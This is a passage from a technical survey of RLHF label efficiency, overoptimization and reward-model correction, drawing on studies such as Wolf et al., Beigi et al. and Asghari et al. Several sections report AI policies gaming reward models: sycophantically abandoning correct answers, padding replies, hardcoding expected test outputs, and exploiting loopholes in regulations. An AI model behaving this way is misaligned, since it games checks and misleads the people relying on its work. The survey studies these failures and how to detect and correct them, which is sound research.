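If answers can be arbitrarily close in quality, lower regret requires more and more queries. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies multi-step tasks in which a person compares two complete attempts. In each round, one attempt comes from the newest policy and the other from the policy before it. The system draws pairs of plausible reward models at random and requests a label only if the paired models' estimates of the difference in reward between the two attempts differ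 by more than ε on average.

Over T rounds, the dependence on T and ε is

regret: about ε × T

queries: about 1/ε²

for any ε down to 1/√T. Over a million rounds, an average loss of 0.1 points takes about 100 queries, while an average loss of 0.001 takes about a million, or one in every round. Halving the loss always takes four times as many labels. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues, which shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. It does not contradict the result of Ji and colleagues, because the hard cases involve smaller and smaller gaps as T grows.

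The factors that these formulas leave out can be far larger than the ones they show. The full query bound also contains d⁴ and κ². If a task has H steps and each can earn up to one point, then

κ = 2 + e^H + e^−H

For ten steps, κ is about 22,000 and its square is about 485 million. If the whole task can earn at most one point, κ is only about 5, however many steps there are. κ therefore grows exponentially with the scale of the total reward, and with the number of steps only if rewards add up across steps.

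This theorem assumes that the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are both weighted sums of known features. A neural reward model does not satisfy this assumption. Wu and Sun have a second algorithm for nonlinear rewards, but its bound contains the eluder dimension, which can be exponentially large for a neural network.

### A bound that depends on the pairs

Worst-case bounds give the same number of labels for an easy set of pairs as for a hard one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, derive a number that depends on the pairs themselves. A developer has a fixed pool of pairs and wants a reward model that predicts the preferred answer in every one of them. The main term in their bound is

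ρ* = the largest value of (variance of the estimated lead) / (lead)², over all pairs in the pool

where the variance is per label, and the labels are divided among the pairs in whatever way makes ρ* smallest. The ratio is roughly the number of labels it takes to tell which answer in a pair is better. Close pairs need many, but labels on one pair also help with others that share its features.

Their example has d pairs, each with its own feature. One pair has a small lead of ε points, and the others each have a lead of one point. An algorithm that always labels the most uncertain pair spreads its labels evenly and needs about d/ε² of them. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated lead from the uncertainty before choosing a pair. It soon stops labelling the clear pairs and needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms,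 that is 200 labels instead of 10,000.

They also prove a lower bound for every method that reliably gets all the pairs right. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ρ* is at most 1.2 times this bound if no lead is larger than two points, 19 times if leads can reach five, and about 2,750 times if they can reach ten.

This near-optimality applies only to the ρ* term. Unlike the simpler algorithm, the one with the guarantee begins with a warm-up phase, and the formula for its labels has very large constants. For 20 features, a pool of 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula gives more than nine million labels for the warm-up. Theorems like this one describe how the number of labels grows, but developers cannot use them to work out how many labels they need.

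Zhao and Jun's goal also differs from staying ahead of an optimizer. Their method uses most of its labels on close pairs, where choosing the wrong answer loses little gold reward. A reward model can pick the right answer in every pair and still score one answer ten points above the other when the gap should be one point, which could push training much too hard toward that answer. Zhao and Jun leave open how accuracy by their measure affects the trained policy. Their theorem requires fixed linear features and a pool without exact ties, so it does not cover a network with all its weights trained or answers outside the pool.

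### Why large leads are expensive

The constants γ and κ come from the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve. If the better answer wins a comparison with probability p, one label carries p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the size of its lead. For a large lead of R points, this is about e^−R.

| Lead in points | Chance that the better answer wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of one point |
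|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The worse answer wins about once in 150 comparisons when it trails by five points, and about once in 400 when it trails by six. A developer needs enough comparisons to see these rare wins before they can tell a five-point gap from a six-point gap.

Exposing a blatant exploit still takes few labels, because they only need to show that people dislike the answer, not how much worse it is. A developer needs many more labels to compare two good answers indirectly, by having each judged against a poor one. Both win nearly every time, so the labels barely show which is better.

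*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a method that makes comparisons of this kind, pairing each answer from the current policy with one from the starting policy. Its bound on the loss contains the factor e^(2R_max), where R_max is the range of the gold reward, so the number of labels the bound requires for a given loss contains the factor e^(4R_max). For a range of five points, that second factor is about 485 million.

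Xie and colleagues' method does remove a different exponential, which online DPO faces when the starting policy almost never gives the best answer. They prove that, in a case with only two answers and a KL penalty of β, online DPO can need about ½ × exp(1/(8β)) labels to find the better one, or about 134,000 for β = 0.01. Their method avoids this by adding a bonus that encourages the policy to try new answers. However, they considered the exponential in R_max "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model".

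### Comparing against better and better answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this exponential is avoidable. In each stage, their algorithm trains a new policy to beat a fixed policy's answers as often as possible. The new policy then becomes the fixed policy for the next stage.

Suppose the best answer is ten points better than the starting policy's answers. In the first stage, it wins 99.995% of comparisons against them, and an answer one point below it wins 99.988%, which is too close for the labels to separate. But an answer only one point above the starting policy's wins just 73%, which is easy to tell apart from 99.995%. The first stage can therefore find an answer clearly better than the starting policy's, though not the best one. Each later stage compares against these improved answers and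 finds better ones in the same way. After about R_max stages, the comparison answers are nearly as good as the best one, so a one-point advantage raises the win rate from 50% to 73%.

The proof depends on a link between win rates and rewards. If an answer leads the comparison answer by at most one point, then

shortfall from the best answer ≤ 20 × R_max × (difference in win rate)

where the difference is between the best answer's win rate and this answer's, both against the same comparison answer. With a range of ten points, an answer whose win rate is one percentage point lower is at most two points worse. For answers with a large lead, the factor could be exponential instead, and the stages exist to avoid that situation.

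Altogether, the algorithm needs about

d × R_max⁷ × log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²

labels to come within ε of the best policy. At a range of ten points, R_max⁷ is ten million, while e^(4R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The seventh power is still large, and it falls below e^(R_max) only when the range exceeds about 21 points. The theorem shows that the number of labels need not grow exponentially with the range, but not that this algorithm needs the fewest labels at five or ten points.

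Chen and colleagues assume that the true reward function is among the candidates and that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. They also assume that the probability of one answer beating the other is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the two answers. The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns a weighted sum of features into an S-shaped curve. They can replace the weighted sum with a more general measure of complexity, but that does not guarantee a useful bound for a neural reward model. The proof also requires an exact optimum at every step, which ordinary network training does not guarantee.

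Their argument for changing the comparison answers applies more widely than the theorem. As a policy improves, its answers beat the starting policy's almost every time, so each new label provides less information about which of the good answers is best. Comparing the policy with a recent version of itself keeps the gap in quality between the answers small. Xie and colleagues warn against drawing both answers from the current policy, because it may then explore too little. Wu and Sun avoid this by drawing one answer from the previous round's policy, and Chen and colleagues avoid it by changing the comparison policy only between stages.

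## After a reward model is corrected, does the policy find new exploits?

Theorems about fixed features cannot establish whether correcting a neural reward model for some exploits also helps against others. Researchers test this by correcting a reward model for known exploits, training a policy on it again, and checking whether gold reward still falls. If gold reward rises for longer than before, the correction helped, but perhaps only against the exploits it covered.

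In all the experiments described here, the corrections came from a gold model, a simulation or an automatic rule instead of people.

### Four rounds of labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. The researchers then fitted a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy on its scores. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and repeated some with a 160-million-parameter proxy.

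In the first round, optimization beyond about 200 nats pushed the average gold score below zero. By the fourth round, a policy trained from the same starting point kept a positive score at the same distances. These distances are at least about 20 times the point at which OpenAI typically saw the true objective begin to fall on other tasks.

One version of the experiment separates the effect of on-policy labels from the effect of having more labels. Each reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 labels, so the first-round and fourth-round models had the same number. The first-round labels covered answers from the starting policy, while the fourth-round labels covered answers from a policy that had already been optimized. The fourth-round model withstood optimization much better, though this version had only four seeds.

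The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. The distributions agreed best when the policy's answers resembled the labelled ones. In every round, the mismatch grew again as the policy moved further from those answers, and it grew fastest in the first round.

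This experiment does not show whether the policy found new exploits, because the researchers measured average gold reward and did not sort the exploits by kind. The remaining overoptimization in the fourth round could come from a new exploit or an old one that the labels only partly corrected.

### Keeping the old labels

After several rounds, a developer has to decide what to do with the labels on answers the policy no longer gives. Wolf and colleagues tried three options: the newest 1,000 labels, 1,000 labels drawn equally from all rounds, and all the labels collected so far. Using all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The mixture from all rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone.

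By the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 labels and the other two held 1,000 each, so its size probably explains much of its advantage. The mixture is a fairer test of whether old labels are worth keeping, and its advantage was small. Pooling is still the obvious choice for a developer who wants to save labels, because all three options require the same labelling and pooling only adds computation when fitting the reward model.

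Keeping old labels in the training data can also stop an exploit from coming back. Suppose the first round of labels teaches the reward model that padding is bad, and the policy then learns to flatter instead. The answers labeled in the third round would include many flattering ones and hardly any padded ones. A reward model trained only on that round would have little evidence that padding is bad, so a policy retrained from its starting point could learn to pad again.

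*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a store of old exploits helped a detector in a similar way. The detector learns to tell exploits from good answers while another model, the Hacker, searches for exploits that get past it. The detector's training data comes partly from a store of earlier exploits that it still has trouble recognizing. The policy they later trained cheated on 18.4% of coding tasks when the store held 1,000 answers and 25.0% when it held 250. Doubling the store to 2,000 made almost no difference, so a modest number of well-chosen old examples may be enough.

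Keeping old reward models was less effective than keeping old labels. With the smaller proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far was not clearly better than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score had come close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

### Recovering an overoptimized policy

Correcting a reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that has already overoptimized. Wolf and colleagues compared policies that restarted from the original starting point in every round with policies that continued from the end of the previous round. Restarting was the most reliable choice. The continuing policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

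The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A policy that has learned to pad almost every answer rarely writes a concise one, so training has few concise answers to reward, even if the corrected reward model scores them correctly.

A third group of policies started from a blend of the latest weights and earlier ones. On average they improved from round to round, but blending did not fix the runs that had overoptimized most. It worked better with the larger reward model, probably because that model had damaged the policies less in earlier rounds.

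Starting again discards whatever useful things the policy learned in the last round. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy instead should stop each round before gold reward peaks. Otherwise, an overoptimized policy writes the answers for the next round of labelling, and the reward model is trained on bad answers with few good ones for comparison.

### A correction that did not hold

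In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. They trained the reward model on clinical psychologists' preferences. In place of gold reward, they used a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps, the score from the reward model kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

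The researchers' main remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and may list a bad habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A second language model checks all new replies for the listed habits and takes off half a point for each one it finds. The list grew to 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length and giving unrequested lectures on psychology. With the penalties, the final benchmark score was 3.80.

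Baldo and colleagues then used the same list to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training, without any new human labels. The preferred reply in each pair had none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and had at least one of the habits. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

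As before, a policy trained on the new reward model improved on the benchmark and then got worse, while its score from the reward model kept rising.

At least six of the 15 descriptions of exploits found with the new reward model closely match earlier ones, including two about restating the patient's words and two about asking several questions at once. The name "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both the old and new lists. The researchers describe the new exploits as mostly different from the old ones, but their lists support a weaker claim. The new reward model still rewarded some of the habits that the extra pairs should have corrected, although the lists do not show whether those habits had become less common.

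The lists would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed the reward model. When the researchers used the original model to train a policy over several turns of conversation, they found 13 penalties that only partly overlapped with the first 20. That run also changed the task, so it is not an exact control, but it suggests two lists can differ without the exploits being new.

Some of the later exploits seem to be new. One is extreme brevity, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." The correction may have caused this. Many of the original penalties were for wordy habits, so replies without those habits were probably shorter. The new reward model could have learned to score short replies higher, much as an ordinary reward model learns to favor long ones.

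### Too few labels, poor pairs or a limit of the model?

A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain why old habits survived. The 15,000 pairs average at least 750 for each of the 20 habits, far more than it takes to correct a blatant exploit. More pairs of the same kind would also have helped with habits not on the list only if the reward model generalized to them.

The way the researchers made the pairs is a more likely cause. They chose preferred replies that the old reward model scored highly, so any exploit missing from the list had a good chance of being in the preferred reply. Training on such a pair reinforces the reward model's preference for that exploit.

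The reward model may also have learned little from many of the pairs. If the preferred reply were drawn at random from the quarter of replies to its prompt that the old reward model scored highest, and the rejected one from all the replies, the old reward model would already rank the preferred reply higher in seven out of eight pairs. The real share was probably lower, because replies with the listed habits tended to score well, but the selection rule did not limit the pairs to ones the old reward model ranked wrongly.

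The experiment does not show a limit of the reward model, because the researchers corrected one model once and did not test a larger one or ask people to judge the new pairs. Test accuracy was 78.48% before the correction and 78.61% after it, but this covers only ordinary pairs, so it is not evidence for or against such a limit.

Any reward model that scores each reply separately cannot measure how often a habit recurs across replies. Under the original reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Baldo and colleagues point out that one such reply is harmless and that the problem is the repetition, which doesn't show up in a comparison between two single replies. Their changing list of penalties can account for it, because they add a penalty when a habit becomes common and drop it when the habit disappears.

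Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had more success with fewer pairs. They trained a policy to find answers that the reward model under attack scored above average but another reward model scored very low. The policy found answers with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. The researchers paired each of these with an ordinary answer that scored above average. The reward model under attack had preferred the wrong answer in every pair.

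They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, fitted a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Ordinary RLHF could then run for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking.

Their search also found exploits that a developer would rarely have seen by waiting for ordinary training to reveal them. The researchers counted a strict success when an answer scored above average on the proxy but in about the bottom 5% on a gold model. Their search succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary training that continued for three times the best number of steps produced such an answer for only 1.3% of the prompts.

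The repeated search's failure to find new exploits is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the search relies on disagreement between two reward models. If both overrate flattery, nothing directs the search toward it. The longer RLHF runs are better evidence, since ordinary training doesn't rely on such disagreement.

Beigi and colleagues tested the same method on other exploits and also retrained a reward model on the exploits their own Hacker had found. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the policy gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed. Code gaming is cheating on coding tasks, for example by hardcoding the tests' expected outputs.

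| Training signal | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained by the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

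Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits removed about three quarters of the added sycophancy but less than half of the added code gaming. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that the policy can get around. But their detector did better even though it also stayed unchanged while the final policy trained, so the lack of updates cannot fully explain the reward model's weaker result. The detector had trained against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, while the reward model had only learned from the Hacker's answers.

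### Which part of the reward changes?

When a label ranks a good answer above an exploit, the reward model can fit it by either lowering the exploit's score or raising the good answer's. Raising the good answer's score is risky, because the reward model may learn to reward some accidental feature of that answer.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies this problem outside language models. It starts from hand-written reward functions that led to bad behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars trained with a reward for average speed learned to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles could not join the highway.

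The researchers compared the exploiting policy's behavior with that of a mediocre reference policy and trained a network to add a correction to the written reward. They simulated the labels using the true reward. Their training rule keeps the correction close to zero wherever the written reward already agrees with the labels. Elsewhere, it tends to lower the reward of the worse behavior rather than raise that of the better one. Like Wolf and colleagues, they pooled the labels from all rounds.

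With standard preference fitting, performance was less stable and lower on average in all four of their test environments. The reward had begun to favor the reference policy's mistakes only because that policy had won its comparisons. Baldo and colleagues' preferred replies may have passed on their own flaws in the same way.

The repaired rewards also worked for new policies trained from scratch. Longer training led to equal or better results in the traffic simulation and in a simulation of pandemic restrictions, but in a simulation of insulin treatment, performance eventually got worse. A correction that worked at one level of optimization could therefore fail at a higher one, even though the labels reflected the true reward.

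Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a new round of corrections in their loop leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes labels without noise and comparisons that cover everything the two policies can do. It does not guarantee that the loop will reach a point where the best policy stops changing. Wolf and colleagues explain that the loop might not reach one in RLHF because small changes in a reward model can cause large changes in the policy, which rules out a standard proof that repeated retraining converges.

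### Patching written rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave a language model simplified versions of real regulations and rewarded it for strategies that scored well under them. A simulator turned each strategy into actions and calculated its score. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, a language model wrote a new rule to close it, which is a very different kind of correction from a label. Later strategies that broke any of the rules earned nothing.

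The researchers continued this for 100 rounds in five environments, including ones about airline tickets, credit cards and drug patents. They found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each environment, 219 in total, and added 198 patches. In most environments the scores peaked early, but new loopholes appeared throughout.

According to Liu and colleagues, many patches changed the wording of the rules without removing the reason a loophole worked. In the drug patent environment, each patch closed one way of delaying cheaper competitors but left others open. The first prevented companies from using several 30-month delays, and later ones limited payments to competitors and extra exclusivity for reformulated versions of the same drug.

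No reward model learns from these patches, so the experiment cannot show how labels generalize. A rule applies only to the strategies its wording covers, while a reward model might learn from labels on several such strategies that they all delay competition. The training also gave a bonus to any strategy that beat the best score so far, which encouraged the search for new loopholes more strongly than ordinary RLHF would.

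The number of loopholes may also overstate how bad the outcome was. In the last round, none of the strategies passed the checks in four environments, and only 17% did in the fifth. The policy was still searching for exploits, but the patches had made them harder to use. Later strategies often relied on the same idea as earlier ones and earned less from it.

### A detector that carries over

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from Beigi and colleagues, who trained a detector on one kind of exploit and tested it on others. The detector takes as input the features that feed the reward model's last layer, rather than the answer itself.

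To find examples of exploits without new human labels, the researchers looked at how this representation changes between a rejected answer and a preferred one. They treated one of the Hacker's answers as a likely exploit if it scored higher than the preferred answer but differed from the rejected one in another direction. During RLHF, the detector estimates the probability that an answer is genuine, and the policy receives

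reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

with γ between 2 and 3. On a test set, the average probability was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%. The reward model itself gave the two groups almost the same average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. It had information that could separate them but did not use it in the score.

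The next table shows how policies behaved when the detector had trained on only one kind of exploit. These runs are separate from those in the earlier table.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

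A detector trained only on sycophancy shortened answers by 91% as much as one trained on length, and the length detector reduced sycophancy by 89% as much as the sycophancy detector. The sycophancy detector achieved only 31% of the possible reduction in code gaming, and the length detector only 23%. A detector trained on code gaming was about half as effective against the other exploits as detectors trained on them.

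The Hacker's behavior also carried over from one exploit to the other. Training it only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nobody had rewarded sycophancy. Training it only on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. Learning one exploit can therefore increase another, even when a single detector has trouble recognizing both. A developer who sees one kind of exploit has reason to check for others, even if a correction for the first does not cover them.

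The test covers only three kinds of exploit, all of which the researchers chose in advance. They also note that the detector may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. If people preferred flattering answers, flattery would lie in the direction that the detector treats as genuine.

### When corrections carry over

Correcting one exploit seems to help correct others that the reward model represents similarly. Sycophancy and excessive length are represented similarly, perhaps because both add text that pleases the reader without making the answer more useful, so labels that correct one may also help correct the other. Code gaming is represented differently and may need its own labels, and Beigi and colleagues recommend separate training data for it.

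The correction also has to teach the reward model what the exploits have in common. The most useful pairs are ones the old reward model gets wrong, where the exploit is the main difference between the answers. If the preferred answers share another feature, such as being short, the reward model may learn that feature instead. Before training, a developer could check whether the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in length, tone or format.

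The experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that even a well-corrected reward model needs new labels once the policy's answers differ greatly from those the reward model was trained on. The gains from relabeling were large at first and flattened after three rounds. This may be because the first labels corrected errors that many answers share, while later labels corrected narrower ones. If exploits were unrelated and equally harmful, each round should have helped about as much as the last until none were left. The small reward models could also have reached the limit of what they could learn, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

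A developer can therefore hope to correct many related exploits by labeling only a few of them, as long as the policy restarts from a sound version and the old labels stay in the training set. Unrelated exploits still need their own labels.

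## How many labels does choosing the queries save in experiments?

If unrelated exploits each need their own labels, a developer will want to use each label where it helps most. In theory, choosing what to label can save exponentially many labels or none. In the experiments on language models described here, the largest savings are about tenfold, partly because of other changes to the training.

### Do more ordinary labels still help?

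Choosing which queries to label matters most if collecting more labels brings little improvement. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that much more preference data yields only insignificant gains. But the gains that levelled off in that study came from adding prompts for training the policy, and the experiment did not vary the number of labels. With more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's score kept rising, while results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then hardly changed. Hou, Du and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training method may be responsible.

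Hou and colleagues trained reward models to recognize correct solutions, using 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and then used the models for best-of-4 and best-of-64 selection. More questions and more solutions per question both improved results, but more questions helped more. Training on five solutions to every question gave better results than training on 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions, although both sets contained 55,000 solutions.

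*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns prompts rather than labels. Raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained policy worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Neither study shows that reward models have stopped benefiting from labels.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 labels

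Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four ways of collecting labels for a policy with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human labeller. It converted its scores for two answers into Bradley–Terry probabilities and drew the winner at random according to them, so the labels were noisy. Each of the 200,000 training prompts received one label. The researchers measured success by win rate, the average probability that the simulated labeller prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

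Offline RLHF collects every label on answers from the starting policy, fits one reward model, and then trains the policy on that model's scores. After every 25,600 labels, periodic RLHF trains a new reward model and policy on all the labels so far, then collects the next labels on the new policy's answers.

Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, and the labeller compares two of them, picked at random. The fourth method, information-directed exploration, works the same way except that it chooses which two of the 16 answers to compare.

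The last two methods also train the policy on comparisons that nobody labels. After each batch of 64 labels, the reward model scores 16 answers to each labelled prompt and 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts. The policy then learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. This takes 32 generated answers for every label. Updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the researchers' online method.

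The comparison favoured offline RLHF in one respect. The researchers saved the offline policy every 160 steps and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, so overoptimization late in training did not lower its result. A full offline run has about 20 saved versions, and comparing them all takes about 20,000 judgements, which the label count excludes. A developer using human labellers would have to pay for these judgements and for any used to tune the methods.

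### Finding the pair with the most disagreement

Information-directed exploration uses an ensemble of 100 small networks that score the same answers. Each network combines the main reward model's score with a fixed random function and a correction learned from the labels. Because all the networks train on the same labels, their scores tend to become similar for answers like the labelled ones. For other answers, the random functions keep the scores apart.

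Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 members predicts the probability that the first answer wins. The method selects for labeling the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.

Suppose half of the members give answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B, and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so a label would favor one half over the other. If all 100 members predict 50%, the average is still 50% but the variance is zero. The method skips that pair because a label on a known tie would add little. A method that selects pairs only by how close the average prediction is to 50% would treat both pairs the same.

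One of the paper's examples is a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Of the 16 answers, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

Disagreement is less reliable for finding exploits. All 100 ensemble members use features from the same large network, so they may all overrate padding by the same amount. On-policy labels may still reveal the padding once it becomes common, but the ensemble does not help find it sooner.

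### What the tenfold saving includes

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels. Twenty thousand is about half the number of comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference.

The two methods differ in much more than the choice of pairs. Offline RLHF labels only the starting policy's answers, while information-directed exploration labels answers from the current policy, updates both models continuously, and trains on extra prompts. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF, although neither chooses its pairs.

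The fairest test of choosing pairs therefore compares information-directed exploration with online RLHF, because both use on-policy labels and similar training. Their reward models differ slightly, since one ends in a small network and the other in a weighted sum, but the small network did not improve the other methods. Choosing the pairs clearly improved the win rate further. The researchers show this as curves and do not state how many labels it saved. The saving must be smaller than the full method's saving over offline RLHF, because online RLHF with random pairs already needed fewer labels than offline RLHF.

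The saving may also differ for larger policies, which can gain less from RLHF. Hou and colleagues found that, with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

### Why did online training collapse?

The win rates of earlier online methods rose for a while and then dropped sharply. Asghari and colleagues could delay the drop by training more slowly, or return to a policy saved before it, but both gave worse results than a small change to the training signal.

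The policy learns from pairs of answers, taken in both orders. For an answer Y compared with Y′, the signal is

P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The researchers add a small positive ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each signal. Without it, a 70% favorite gets +0.20 and its rival gets −0.20. With ε = 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, and two equally good answers both get +0.05 instead of zero. With the nudge, the online runs no longer collapsed.

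The paper does not explain the collapse, but the negative signals are a likely cause. Making a good answer more likely moves the policy towards a particular text, but when a bad answer becomes less likely, the lost probability can go to any other text, including nonsense. Hou and colleagues reduced a similar stability problem by multiplying negative rewards by a constant below one, reasoning that negative signals in DPO can produce abnormal outputs. The nudge also weakens negative signals relative to positive ones.

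The nudge adds no labels and does not change how the reward model learns from them, so a shortage of labels cannot fully explain the collapse. Gold reward can fall because the optimizer is unstable, even when the reward model is good enough to support further training. A developer who sees this should check the training method before buying more labels.

The online methods also penalize the policy for moving away from a running average of its recent weights, rather than from the starting policy. This slows the policy but does not give it a fixed KL budget. The paper reports its results as win rates for a given number of labels, so they do not show how far K* moved.

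### Would one million labels match one billion?

Asghari and colleagues project that their method with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted the win rate of each method with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

The reported figures are enough to calculate how the two values of b compare. Going from the first match to the second multiplies the labels by 50 for information-directed exploration, from 20,000 to 1 million, and by 5,000 for offline RLHF, from 200,000 to 1 billion. Both curves have to reduce the losses by the same factor over these ranges, so

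b(information-directed) / b(offline) = log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2

The ratio is approximate because the first match took somewhat fewer than 20,000 labels. Ten times as many labels would reduce the loss by 21% for offline RLHF if b were 0.1, and by 40% for information-directed exploration if b were 0.22.

The projected saving is very sensitive to this ratio. The table keeps the match between 20,000 and 200,000 labels fixed and changes only the ratio.

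| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels that 1 million would match | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71-fold |
| 2 | 500 million | 500-fold |
| 2.18 (the projection) | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500-fold |

The projection also goes far beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so 1 million labels is five times the largest possible run and 1 billion is 5,000 times. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving depends on the chosen formula, which assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If a 9-billion-parameter policy or offline RLHF levels off below that, no single factor describes the saving at 1 million labels.

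Even if the curves are right, reward grows slowly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of w corresponds to a lead of log(w/(1 − w)) points over the starting policy. Substituting the fitted curve gives

lead = log( 2 × (n/a)^b − 1 )

which is close to b × log n plus a constant once n is well above a. With the same illustrative values of b, ten times as many labels eventually add about 0.23 points for offline RLHF and 0.5 for information-directed exploration. This conversion is also a calculation from the reported formula, and it treats the average win rate as if it came from a single prompt. It agrees with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured, somewhere between √log M and log M.

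If choosing the queries gave an exponential saving, as in binary search, the number of offline labels needed for a match would grow exponentially with n, so the lead would grow in proportion to n. The fitted curves instead imply that the number of offline labels grows as n to the power 2.2. Active learning theory also predicts a power law when labels include many near-ties, although the power in that example was 1.5 and the theory did not include on-policy labels.

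The number of labels could therefore still grow exponentially with the KL budget, but more slowly. Suppose policies with equal win rates also support equal KL budgets, and K can grow in step with log M for offline labels. Each additional nat would then take 2.7 times as many offline labels, but only about 1.6 times as many labels with information-directed exploration.

### A tenfold saving with a fixed policy

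An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), isolated the effect of choosing pairs by keeping the policy fixed and training only a small reward model on top of it. The researchers measured success with best-of-100 selection, which moves a policy by about 3.6 nats. A larger reward model again simulated the labeller, with enough noise that two labels on the same pair would have agreed only about 62% of the time.

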